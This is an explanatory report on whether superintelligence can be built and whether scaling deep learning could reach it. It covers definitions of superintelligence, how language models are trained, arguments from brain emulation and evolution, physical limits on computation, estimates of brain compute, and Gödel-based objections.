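# Can superintelligence be built, and can scaling up deep learning get there?

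## What superintelligence means, and three questions about reaching it

Superintelligence usually means a hypothetical intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", a definition the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The idea is older than the word, and in 1965 the statistician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that would surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he expected it to design even better machines.

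For decades the idea of superintelligence stayed mostly outside academic research. Many of the largest AI organisations now aim to build human-level AI within the next decade. In the Google DeepMind study *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) ask what would follow it. People disagree about whether anything in logic, mathematics or physics rules out a superintelligent machine, and about whether deep learning, the technique behind today's AI, would produce one if companies kept building bigger and better models.

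### Smarter than whom, and at what

An earlier paper, *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998), defines superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom. A program that only plays chess does not qualify, however well it plays. Bostrom left open whether the intellect is conscious and what it is made of (he mentions a digital computer, a network of computers and "cultured cortical tissue"). He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they do things no individual can, they are not intellects, and nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

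The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, offered a ladder with three rungs:

- **AI** is at least as intelligent as an average human.
- **AI+** is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- **AI++**, his other name for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

The gap between AI+ and AI++ is easy to underestimate. A machine slightly better than the best mathematician at mathematics and the best lawyer at law might transform the economy and still be nowhere near as far beyond the smartest human as that human is beyond a mouse. Chalmers therefore gives a separate argument for each step.

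The ladder also presupposes that intelligence is one quantity, which many psychologists and philosophers doubt. Chalmers's reply is that his reasoning can run on some specific capacity instead, such as the ability to write programs. Genewein and colleagues lean on a formal measure that two of them, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, published in 2007. It scores an agent π by the reward it collects across every environment μ that a computer could simulate:

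$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here V is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces that environment, so simple environments count for more. No computer can calculate the score exactly, but it is useful for making sense of the claim that intelligence lies on a continuum that extends beyond the human level.

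Their informal standard for superintelligence is much higher than Bostrom's. A superintelligence would have to reliably do better than tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. They compare it with groups because an AI can run as millions of copies at once, which blurs the distinction between an individual and an organisation.

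Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a lower target than superintelligence, is AI that matches human ability across the full range of cognitive tasks. Writers differ over which human it should match. Genewein and colleagues choose the median person, while Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), choose a well-educated adult. They score AI systems on ten broad abilities from a standard psychological theory of human cognition, each weighted at 10%, using tests adapted from those psychologists give to people. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and its GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%.

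Both models are old by now, but their uneven scores are still instructive. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and zero for storing new long-term memories. Researchers call such a profile "jagged". A jagged system can beat most people at difficult work and still not be AGI, because this definition requires it to match people in every area. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition also leaves unclear whether a system that performs only when prompted would qualify.

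All these definitions concern performance. Chalmers is explicit about this: he measures intelligence entirely by behaviour and sets aside whether a machine understands anything. So an obstacle to copying the human mind need not prevent a machine from outperforming it. Someone who argues that superintelligence is impossible because machines can never have some human trait, such as consciousness, still has to show that the performance depends on that trait.

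A machine can sometimes surpass people without copying human thought. DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) beat Stockfish, the chess engine that grandmasters train against, without being given any example games, and nobody had to work out how grandmasters think. Chess has exact rules and a clear winner, so the result doesn't carry over to every field, but anyone who claims that a particular ingredient of human thought is necessary has to show why. Copying human thought also isn't enough to surpass it. A faithful computer copy of an ordinary brain would count as AI on Chalmers's ladder, but making the copy more faithful would not move it any higher.

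### Possible, feasible, reachable

When someone calls superintelligence impossible, they may be answering any of three questions.

- **Possibility in principle:** do logic, mathematics or physics forbid a machine that far exceeds human intelligence?
- **Feasibility:** could anyone build one with the time, energy, money and computing power that people could actually have?
- **Incremental reach:** would today's deep learning, scaled up and gradually refined, produce one?

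If incremental improvement can produce superintelligence, then superintelligence is both possible and feasible. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI shows why the converse does not hold.

AIXI treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world it is in. It gives each hypothesis a starting weight that halves with every extra bit in the shortest program for it. After each observation, it updates the weights by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on new evidence. Then it picks the action with the highest expected long-run reward, averaged over all the hypotheses not yet ruled out. AIXI provably achieves the highest possible score on the Legg–Hutter measure.

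No program can complete the calculation that AIXI requires. But programs can approximate it, and some are guaranteed to improve as they get more computing power. So if the physical world is computable (most researchers assume it is, though the physicist Roger Penrose doubts it), the mathematics gives a method for producing ever more intelligent behaviour, with no sign of a limit at the human level.

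Whether superintelligence is feasible to build is a separate question. The computing that the brute-force approximations need for each equal step in intelligence grows very rapidly, and Genewein and colleagues call even the more realistic versions impractical. Whether incremental progress can reach superintelligence is also an open question. They suggest that training a huge network to predict text may be a rough, practical approximation of AIXI's method of prediction, but they say the arguments for this are neither complete nor conclusive.

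A claim that a problem is infeasible normally applies to a particular method of solving it. For example, checking every possible continuation of a chess game would give perfect play, but no computer will ever finish doing so. The problem is intractable by this method, meaning that it is solvable in principle but the computation required grows too fast. Chess programs still became superhuman, by searching selectively and estimating who is ahead. An argument that machine intelligence is intractable therefore has to cover every method, or at least every method that people might use.

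### How a language model is made

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, an algorithm that adjusts the strength of connections between simple units as it gains experience. Deep learning uses the same idea on a vast scale. For a long time, though, most AI researchers preferred to write rules by hand. In the 1970s, researchers asked doctors how they recognise bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules.

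A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a **weight**, adds up the results, applies a simple function and passes the answer on. In an image network the early layers may come to detect edges and the deeper ones faces, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains. No programmer specifies those features. They emerge from training, which repeats one cycle an enormous number of times:

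1. The network receives an example and produces an output.
2. A formula turns the error in that output into a single number, the loss L.
3. Calculus gives, for every weight w, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly.
4. The training program moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss: w becomes w − η·∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step.

The adjustable numbers, mostly weights, are the network's **parameters**. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion of them and GPT-3 had 175 billion.

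A **large language model** (LLM) is a network of this kind whose basic task is to predict the next piece of text. It assigns a probability to each possible continuation, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual one. In the sentence "The capital of France is Paris", if the network gives "Paris" a probability of 0.2, the loss on that word is about 1.6; at 0.9, it is about 0.1. To lower the loss across a large share of the written record, the network has to represent much of what the text is about. Nearly all LLMs use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Its "attention" mechanism lets the network weigh earlier words by how much they matter for predicting the next one.

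Developers call this stage **pretraining**. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. **Training compute** is the total arithmetic involved, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. In July 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks training compute, listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. Twice that much compute would be enough to train GPT-2 a million times, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?* in the publication Transformer.

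A pretrained network continues text, but it doesn't always answer questions well. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers, and then by **reinforcement learning**, in which the model produces an answer, something scores it, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scores at first came from human preferences, but increasingly they come from automatic checks, such as running code to see whether it works or verifying a mathematical answer.

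After that, the developers normally freeze the weights. The same model can still do more if it writes out a long chain of intermediate reasoning before it answers, which takes more computing per question. Developers can also surround it with software that lets it search the web, run programs and keep notes, which turns it into an "agent" that pursues a goal over many steps.

Much recent progress came from these later stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* dates this shift to after January 2025. According to Genewein and colleagues, the training that follows general pretraining has begun to use as much computing power as pretraining itself, and even more.

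### What counts as incremental

The shift made it less clear what "scaling" means. Everyone knew what the word referred to while progress meant larger networks and more text. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, what the scaling hypothesis now claimed. Patel noted that published scaling laws, the fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data and compute, covered pretraining, and that no public equivalent existed for reinforcement learning. Amodei replied that his hypothesis had not changed since 2017, when he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", which was never about language models in particular. He still thinks the same seven things matter, including compute and the quantity and quality of data, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*.

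Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and left to start the company Safe Superintelligence, said in a November 2025 interview that AI was moving from an age of scaling to an age of research (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Ilya Sutskever*). He predicted that another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform what AI can do (*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, 2025).

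If a model improved through reinforcement learning, Amodei could take it as evidence that more compute works, while Sutskever could take it as evidence that a new idea was needed. A prediction about "scaling" is hard to test until its author says whether the word includes new training methods or only more compute.

Genewein and colleagues distinguish "evolutions" of the current paradigm from "paradigm shifts". Evolutions include longer memory, learning that continues after release, and better training for agents, while shifts include completely new architectures or training procedures. The distinction is useful, but they identify evolutions partly by how many researchers work on them, so a radical idea could become an evolution just by becoming popular. A more reliable test is whether the change needs a new basic principle. In this report, an *incremental* approach consists of scaling plus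 gradual refinement of existing deep-learning methods, and *scaling* means increasing parameters, data and compute without changing the method.

| Change | Scaling alone? | Incremental? |
|---|---|---|
| Larger network, more text, longer pretraining | Yes | Yes |
| Adding reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | No | Yes: the same kind of network, with weights adjusted in small steps |
| Ten times more of that reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes |
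| Training a model to reason at length, or to use tools | No | Yes |
| Weights that keep changing while people use the model | No | Only if existing training methods can do it |
| General intelligence from trial and error, with no human text | No | No: it replaces the main source of what models know |
| A language model joined to a system of explicit symbols and rules | No | No, if the symbols do the work that the network cannot |

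The lower rows are debatable. AlphaZero already learned by trial and error without human games, but using this technique instead of pretraining as the source of *general* knowledge would be new. Genewein and colleagues class reinforcement-learning-based pretraining as a possible paradigm shift. They also report fairly broad agreement that the current recipe alone will not reach even human-level AGI. Few people now defend scaling in the strict sense, so the serious dispute is about the incremental approach.

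### The main positions

Chalmers thinks that, on balance, machines that match and then exceed human intelligence are possible in principle. Roger Penrose and the philosopher J. R. Lucas use Gödel's theorem in mathematical logic to argue that human thought goes beyond anything a computer can do. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith hold that minds are complex systems that mathematics cannot model well enough to reproduce. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues question whether building such machines is feasible, arguing that learning human-like intelligence from data is intractable.

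Most of the investment depends on the answer to the incremental question. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* surveys the doubters. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said that "just" scaling LLMs will not produce human-level AI, and he is building systems that learn an abstract model of how the world works. David Silver, who led DeepMind's reinforcement-learning research, is pursuing systems that learn from experience without human data. Yuan Cao, another former DeepMind scientist, wants to combine language models with symbolic reasoning. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, takes a middle position. He says existing techniques might scale to AGI with some innovation, but he sees a roughly even chance that one or two big ideas are still missing.

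Other researchers would build on biology, with computers that contain living neurons, digital emulations of whole brains, or implants that connect a brain to a machine. Bostrom's definition allows for all of these. Chalmers counts even a person who thinks partly with built-in computing hardware as artificial, so a sufficiently enhanced human could qualify as AI+.

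## What brains, evolution and physics show about what is possible

The human brain is a physical object, so a physical object can have human-level intelligence. Chalmers builds on this fact in *The Singularity*, giving two arguments that people could create human-level AI, one from copying the brain and one from evolution. He then argues that they could create AI that surpasses human level. He lays out each argument as a short list of premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

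He says AI will come "before long", meaning within centuries, provided there are no "defeaters", meaning disasters, lack of interest or deliberate prevention. A war or a worldwide ban that stopped AI research would therefore not prove him wrong.

### Copying a brain

The emulation argument runs as follows:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
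3. If people emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Emulating a brain here means simulating its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. A "machine" is any complex system whose parts behave and interact according to laws. Hearts and kidneys are machines by this definition, and Chalmers thinks brains are too.

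Some dualists object that the brain is not a machine, because a non-physical part of the mind affects what it does. This objection works only if non-physical processes change the behaviour of neurons in ways that no artificial system could reproduce. Chalmers, who is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness, sees little evidence for such processes. Even if consciousness does help to cause behaviour, he sees little reason to think that its role is impossible to emulate, though he does not consider the matter entirely settled.

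Lucas and Penrose use Gödel's theorem to argue against artificial intelligence. Chalmers replies that an artificial intelligence need not be a computer in the ordinary sense. Penrose thinks the brain is a mechanical system that exploits unusual quantum processes, and engineers might build a device that exploits them too. If Penrose were right, superintelligence might still be possible, but today's deep learning might be unable to reach it because it runs on ordinary chips.

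There are two reasons to think people will be able to emulate a brain. The first is that a brain consists of microscopic physical processes, which a simulation can in principle follow as closely as anyone likes. The second is that biology is progressing steadily. The first reason is much stronger evidence that emulation is possible than that it is feasible, because simulating every atom in a brain would take an impractical amount of computing. In practice, a model of cells and their connections, without most of the chemistry, would have to capture whatever matters for behaviour.

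In a symposium on Chalmers's article, Arkady Plotnitsky objected that the brain may be too complex for anyone to emulate soon. Chalmers answered with a rough schedule. He thought it more than likely that by 2100 scientists would simulate individual cells, their connections and the way those connections change. He allowed another century for any remaining structure inside neurons and in the brain as a whole, and a third for the body and its surroundings. These are only seat-of-the-pants estimates, as he said himself. But his argument allows for a schedule this slow, so an opponent has to claim that neuroscientists will remain unable to emulate a brain for hundreds of years.

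The last premise is that an emulated brain would be an AI. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block have argued that such a system might behave like a person but have no mind. Chalmers defines intelligence by behaviour, so he can set this worry aside. Other commentators thought that intelligence depends on having a body or living in a culture. Chalmers replied that, if so, engineers could give the system a robot body and other intelligent systems to interact with, or simulate the surroundings along with the brain, which would take more resources.

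### Repeating what evolution did

Emulation needs a finished brain to copy. The evolutionary argument needs only the fact that a process without any foresight made one:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced it, people can produce AI before long.
3. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

The middle step relies on the idea that people can plan, and should therefore reach the same result much faster than a process that cannot. Chalmers adds the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises to answer the objection that evolution had supernatural help or relied on processes that no machine could repeat. This makes the step from evolution to engineering more plausible, and anyone who raises the objection has to deny that intelligence evolved in an ordinary way.

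A more serious difficulty is the scale of evolution, which worked on enormous numbers of animals at once for hundreds of millions of years. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom judged that the computing needed to replicate that history would stay out of reach even if computers kept improving at their historical pace for another century. Chalmers answers that nobody needs to replicate it. People need a process that, like evolution, produces an intelligent system, and it can take a completely different route. This reply is reasonable, because natural selection favours whatever helps an animal leave offspring, and intelligence only sometimes helps. A designer who selects for intelligence directly can skip a great deal, but nobody knows how much, and Chalmers concedes that he has no conclusive argument that the necessary complexity is within reach.

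Evolution may have produced human intelligence by luck, so our existence doesn't show that producing intelligence is easy. Even if intelligent life arises on only one suitable planet in a vast number, its inhabitants will see that evolution produced them, just as they would if it were easy. Shulman and Bostrom, in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), call this an observation selection effect. Observers always find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, because otherwise they would not be there. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives the example that observers would have the same evidence whether intelligence evolves on one Earth-like planet in 10 or one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

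Shulman and Bostrom looked for evidence that the selection effect does not bias. Octopuses, crows and elephants all evolved considerable intelligence along separate lines. Human observers would exist whether or not octopuses were clever, so clever octopuses are evidence that some kinds of intelligence evolve easily. But these animals share a distant ancestor with humans, and that ancestor's nervous system may itself have evolved by luck. None of them reached human-level intelligence either, so the step from a crow's intelligence to a human's could still be the improbable part.

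Another way out is the "self-indication assumption", which says that your existence favours hypotheses on which there are more observers like you. If intelligence evolves easily, the universe contains many more intelligent beings, so your existence is evidence that it evolves easily. Chalmers is fairly sympathetic to this assumption, but it is contentious, and other rules give different answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion that selection effects "do not cripple the evolutionary argument". Chalmers was more cautious after reading them, and relied mainly on the emulation argument, with the evolutionary argument in a secondary role.

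If brains evolved through extreme luck, that would weaken only the inference that a similar search would succeed again. Brains would still exist, and neuroscientists could still study and copy them.

### Getting past human level

Neither argument shows that AI can go beyond human level. To get further, Chalmers introduces the **extendible method**, a way of making intelligent systems that people can easily improve so that it yields more intelligent ones. If the first human-level AI comes from an extendible method, then by definition people will soon be able to improve the method and build something smarter. The argument therefore depends on the claim that human-level AI will come from an extendible method, or from one that soon leads to an extendible method.

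Some methods of creating human-level intelligence do not clearly extend to superintelligence. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but parents cannot have more intelligent children by getting better at reproducing, though genetic engineering might change that. Brain emulation has the same limitation, because making a copy more accurate does not make it more intelligent than the original. Emulation could still help indirectly. Emulated researchers might run on faster hardware or work in large groups, and scientists could learn how intelligence works by altering an emulated brain and observing the effects.

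Machine learning looks much more extendible. Designers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training, and neither has a natural stopping point at human level. Artificial evolution, which produces programs through repeated variation and selection, can be extended in similar ways. Chalmers thinks that if AI is possible, one of these two methods should be able to produce it.

The word "easily" in the definition is questionable. A method could improve steadily for years and then level off just below the best humans, perhaps because it learned mainly from human examples. Calling machine learning extendible does not rule this out. Finding out whether deep learning keeps improving beyond that point requires studying deep learning itself. However, Chalmers needs only a small extension to get from a human-level machine to one slightly smarter than the smartest human. For the much larger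 step to superintelligence, he relies on Good's idea of machines that design better machines.

An opponent might reply that there is nothing above human level to climb to, or not much. Chalmers considers three versions of this objection:

- Humans are at or near the highest intelligence that any system could have.
- Humans are at a *local* maximum: smarter systems are possible, but no series of small improvements leads from minds like ours to them.
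- Smarter systems are possible, but humans are not clever enough to build anything above their own level.

He finds all three implausible, mostly because each requires a coincidence. Human intelligence evolved recently, and it would be surprising if evolution had reached a universal ceiling just then. A local maximum blocks progress only if every change to a design must be an improvement. Intelligence can vary in an enormous number of ways, which makes it less likely that none of them would help, and designers can also jump to a distant design that looks promising. Evolution cannot do this, because every intermediate animal has to survive.

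The AI researcher Drew McDermott granted that machines might surpass the best humans but doubted that they could go far beyond them. He thought it would be surprising if the lowest level of intelligence that can support a civilisation were also the highest level possible. Chalmers thought it would be just as surprising if it were *close* to the highest, though he admitted that he could not prove this. Superhuman chess programs provide some evidence for his view, since they show that the best human players were nowhere near the limit of chess. Chess is a narrow skill, and general intelligence could have a lower ceiling, but anyone who argues that it does needs to explain what that ceiling is.

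Chalmers also has an argument that applies even if there are no better ways of thinking left to discover. He imagines a being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. A human physicist might be able to follow all of its reasoning, but it would still be able to do far more than we can.

### Speed, heat and the limits of matter

Physics partly determines how plausible the fallback is. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* compares the speeds of neurons and chips. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second, ten million times as many. Nerve fibres carry signals at up to 120 metres a second, while light in an optical link travels at nearly 300 million metres a second.

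The difference in signal speed affects how large a mind can be. A nerve signal at 120 metres a second needs a little over a millisecond to cross 15 centimetres of brain. In that time light travels more than 350 kilometres, so a machine the size of a building, or even a city, could send signals between its parts faster than a brain can.

Chips tick much faster than neurons fire, but a machine would not necessarily think faster by the same ratio. Billions of neurons work at the same time, so a brain does much more between one firing of a neuron and the next than a chip does in one tick. A computer that imitates a brain has to perform many operations for each neuron. Even if a machine thought ten million times as fast as a person, and so got through five years of thinking in about 16 seconds, it would still have to wait for cell cultures to grow in its experiments.

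Heat sets a more fundamental limit. In *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* (1961), Rolf Landauer asked whether a computer must release some minimum amount of heat however well engineers build it. He pictured one bit of memory as a particle in a landscape with two valleys, where the left valley stands for 0 and the right valley for 1. Erasing the bit means making the particle end up in the right valley, whichever valley it started in.

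If you know the particle is on the left, you can push it over the hill and recover the energy you used as it comes down the other side, and if you know it is already on the right, you can leave it alone. But a computer applies the same push whatever the bit contains. Landauer showed that, without friction, no single push can leave the particle on the right whichever side it starts on. Frictionless motion can also run in reverse, and in reverse this push would take a particle from one starting point to two different destinations, which is impossible under the laws of mechanics. Erasing a bit therefore needs friction, which gives off heat.

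The minimum heat per erased bit is

$$E = k\,T \ln 2$$

where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At room temperature, 300 kelvin, this comes to about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, so if it spent all its energy on erasing bits at this minimum cost it could erase

$$\frac{20}{3 \times 10^{-21}} \approx 7 \times 10^{21}$$

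of them every second. Body temperature is only slightly higher and gives nearly the same figure.

Neither brains nor chips come close to this efficiency. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a study for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, reports that a single spike in a typical neuron of the cortex releases more than ten billion times as much heat as Landauer's minimum for one bit. The V100, a widely used AI chip of that period, used about a billion times the minimum for each FLOP. This comparison overstates the waste because each FLOP erases many bits, but even per erased bit, digital computers still used between 100,000 and a million times the minimum.

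Landauer's limit also applies only to erasing information. Landauer believed that useful computers had to erase, because a machine that never did would fill up with intermediate results. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that any computation can in principle be done entirely in reversible steps, which lose no information. A reversible machine can save its intermediate results and then run backwards to clear them. Nobody knows how to build a fast, practical computer that comes near this ideal, but Bennett's result means that Landauer's formula sets no absolute limit on how much thinking 20 watts can support.

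Energy does limit the speed of a computation. Hans Bremermann proposed a bound of this kind in 1962. As *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone from the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (2023) explains, it is a maximum rate for any isolated physical system, and it follows from constants of nature such as the speed of light and Planck's constant. It comes to roughly 10⁵⁰ bits a second for each kilogram of matter. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), notes that critics accused Bremermann of misreading the uncertainty principle, and he derives a limit from a later theorem. A quantum system with average energy E needs a minimum time to change from one state to another that is fully distinguishable from it. It can therefore perform at most

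$$\frac{2E}{\pi\hbar}$$

operations a second, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. Lloyd applies the formula to an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram. If all of its mass became available as energy, by E = mc², it could perform about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Dividing the work among more processors would not raise the total, because each would have less energy and run more slowly.

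The memory of such a laptop would look like a thermonuclear explosion, and Lloyd says that engineers may never reach these limits. Ordinary computers fall so far short because nearly all their energy is locked up in the mass of their parts and because they use billions of electrons to store one bit. His figure shows only that the laws of physics allow far more computation than a brain performs.

How much intelligence the extra computation would add depends on the method. Even the ultimate laptop might not achieve much intelligence with a method as inefficient as the brute-force approximations of AIXI.

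### How much computing a brain does

If a brain needed anything like 10⁵⁰ operations a second, no computer could match it. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts to estimate how much computing would be *enough* to perform the brain's tasks, given the right software. He did not assume that a brain works like a computer.

His main estimate starts with the brain's parts:

- The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the junctions between neurons.
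- A spike reaches each synapse between 0.1 and 1 times a second on average, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ events a second.
- Each event takes between 1 and 100 FLOP to model. The low figure covers a single change in the receiving neuron's voltage, and the high one leaves room for more complicated chemistry and for some models of learning.

Multiplying these gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP a second. Computing when each of the 100 billion neurons should fire takes about the same range. Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ is more likely than not enough to do the brain's tasks, and he puts less than a 10% chance on their requiring more than 10²¹.

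The range is wide because neuroscientists disagree about which details matter. If a model had to update every synapse a thousand times a second, whether or not a spike arrived, it would need at least 10¹⁷ FLOP a second for that alone. Scaling up from some artificial networks that predict how cells in the retina respond gives an estimate of 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP a second for the whole brain.

Counting parts can also give a figure that is far too high. Carlsmith tries the method on the V100 chip, pretending not to know how the chip works. The V100 has about 20 billion transistors and runs at about a billion clock cycles a second, so assuming one FLOP per transistor per cycle gives 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs a second. The chip performs about 10¹⁴, so the estimate is 200,000 times too high.

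As a check, Carlsmith uses Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. An ordinary operation on 8-bit numbers erases at least 8 bits, so a conventional computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform at most about 9 × 10²⁰ of them a second. This is not a strict ceiling for the brain, which might compute in a way that erases fewer bits. Carlsmith still thinks that matching the brain is very unlikely to require more computing than this, mainly because experts told him that the brain's warm, noisy and wasteful machinery is badly suited to computing without erasing bits.

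| System | Operations per second |
|---|---|
| Human brain, Carlsmith's plausible range | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| V100 chip, about $10,000 in 2020 | 10¹⁴ |
| Fugaku supercomputer, about $1 billion | 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Conventional 8-bit arithmetic on 20 watts at Landauer's limit | at most 9 × 10²⁰ |
| Lloyd's one-kilogram computer | at most 5 × 10⁵⁰ |

By these estimates, one supercomputer could already do arithmetic fast enough in 2020, and a handful of chips may have been able to as well. Carlsmith warns that this doesn't mean the machines in the table could think. A computer also needs enough memory, data transfer fast enough to keep its processors busy and, most of all, the right software, which he says "may be very hard to create".

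### Time, cost and method

The brain proves that human-level intelligence can exist, but we can't use it to predict when a machine will be that intelligent. Three people who thought such a machine was possible gave estimates that differ by decades. I. J. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. In 1993 the novelist Vernor Vinge predicted greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. Chalmers, writing in 2010, said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he gave it a better than even chance before 2100.

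The brain also provides little evidence about how much computing it would take to create an AI system. Carlsmith's figures are for *running* a finished system, and creating one can take vastly more. He gives the example of an image-recognition network that takes about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹, a billion times as many, to train.

At 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, a brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in its first thirty years. Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶, some 500 times more. Even if the brain's speed is at the top of Carlsmith's range, the training run used about five times as much computing as those thirty years. So if a model of this size still lacks some ability that an ordinary thirty-year-old has, too little computing is not the obvious explanation. The cause could be the method, the data, or the lack of something evolution built into the brain before birth. In that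 last case, the computing needed for training might be closer to what evolution used than to what a brain uses in one lifetime.

Chalmers says that his arguments do not show how AI will first arrive. He doubts that programmers will write it by hand, but he leaves open emulation, artificial evolution and machine learning. He notes that researchers had made optimistic predictions for each new approach and been disappointed. In 2010 he thought that software was the main bottleneck and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

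Even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues for stopping the development of superintelligence, say it "isn't clear" whether big obstacles remain. In an online supplement, *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, they write that minor adjustments to current techniques might be enough, or might produce AI that can build the rest. They also write that the field might need more insights like those behind AlphaZero and AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the current boom. They expect researchers to overcome any remaining obstacles because the field has done so repeatedly and has far more researchers now than in 2012.

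This forecast is based on a track record, and the evidence from brains and physics adds only that no known law forbids success. The record supports the incremental approach more than it supports scaling alone. AlexNet and AlphaZero were both deep neural networks whose weights changed in small steps during training, but they differed from earlier systems in more than size.

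## Arguments from Gödel's theorem and the limits of computation

The laws of physics allow far more computation than a brain performs. Some philosophers and mathematicians object that no amount of computation could do everything a human mind does. Their best-known argument starts from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931.

A **formal system** consists of axioms and fixed rules for deriving further statements from them, all precise enough for a computer to apply. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. According to Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal system that can do basic arithmetic cannot prove every true statement of arithmetic.

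Gödel showed how to construct, for any such system, an arithmetical sentence G that amounts to "this system cannot prove G". If the system proved G, it could also prove that it had done so, which amounts to proving that G is false, and it would be inconsistent. So a consistent system cannot prove G, and since that is what G states, G is true. Gödel's second theorem is that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

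### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used the first theorem to argue that minds are not machines:

1. A machine has a definite number of parts and types of operation, so with enough time and paper someone could write out its workings as a formal system.
2. The statements of arithmetic that the machine can produce as true are the ones this system can prove.
3. If the machine is consistent and can do simple arithmetic, its system has a Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot produce as true.
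4. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true.
5. So no machine can do everything that a mind can do.

An engineer could add the missing sentence to the machine's axioms, but the resulting system would have a Gödel sentence of its own. Lucas argued that even a machine with a built-in routine for adding Gödel sentences one after another would have one it could not prove.

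Alan Turing had answered this kind of argument in 1950. He pointed out that people get things wrong too, and that outwitting one machine in this way is a "petty triumph" over that machine alone. Lucas replied that he was asking whether minds and machines are the same, not which is superior. He accepted that a machine might outdo human minds in nearly all respects. He also accepted that people might one day build something too complicated to predict from its parts, though he would call it a mind rather than a machine.

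If Lucas is right, no machine could have all the cognitive abilities of a human, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* explains. But superintelligence in Bostrom's sense only has to exceed people in *virtually* all domains of interest. A machine that beat everyone at science, business and politics would qualify even if it failed to recognise its own Gödel sentence.

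### Can people see what the machine cannot?

The argument also has a gap at step 4. Gödel's reasoning shows that G is true *if* the system is consistent, and the system can prove that conditional statement as well as a person can. To conclude that G is true, the person has to know that the system is consistent. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, points out that a system matching all of human reasoning might be as complex as the brain itself, and there is no reason to think anyone could tell whether it was consistent.

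People can do better than simpler systems. Mathematicians are confident that the standard axioms of arithmetic are consistent, so they accept the Gödel sentence for those axioms. But a computer that works with the stronger axioms of set theory can prove that sentence too. Lucas needs a system that can do everything else the person can do, and against such a system the person has no obvious advantage.

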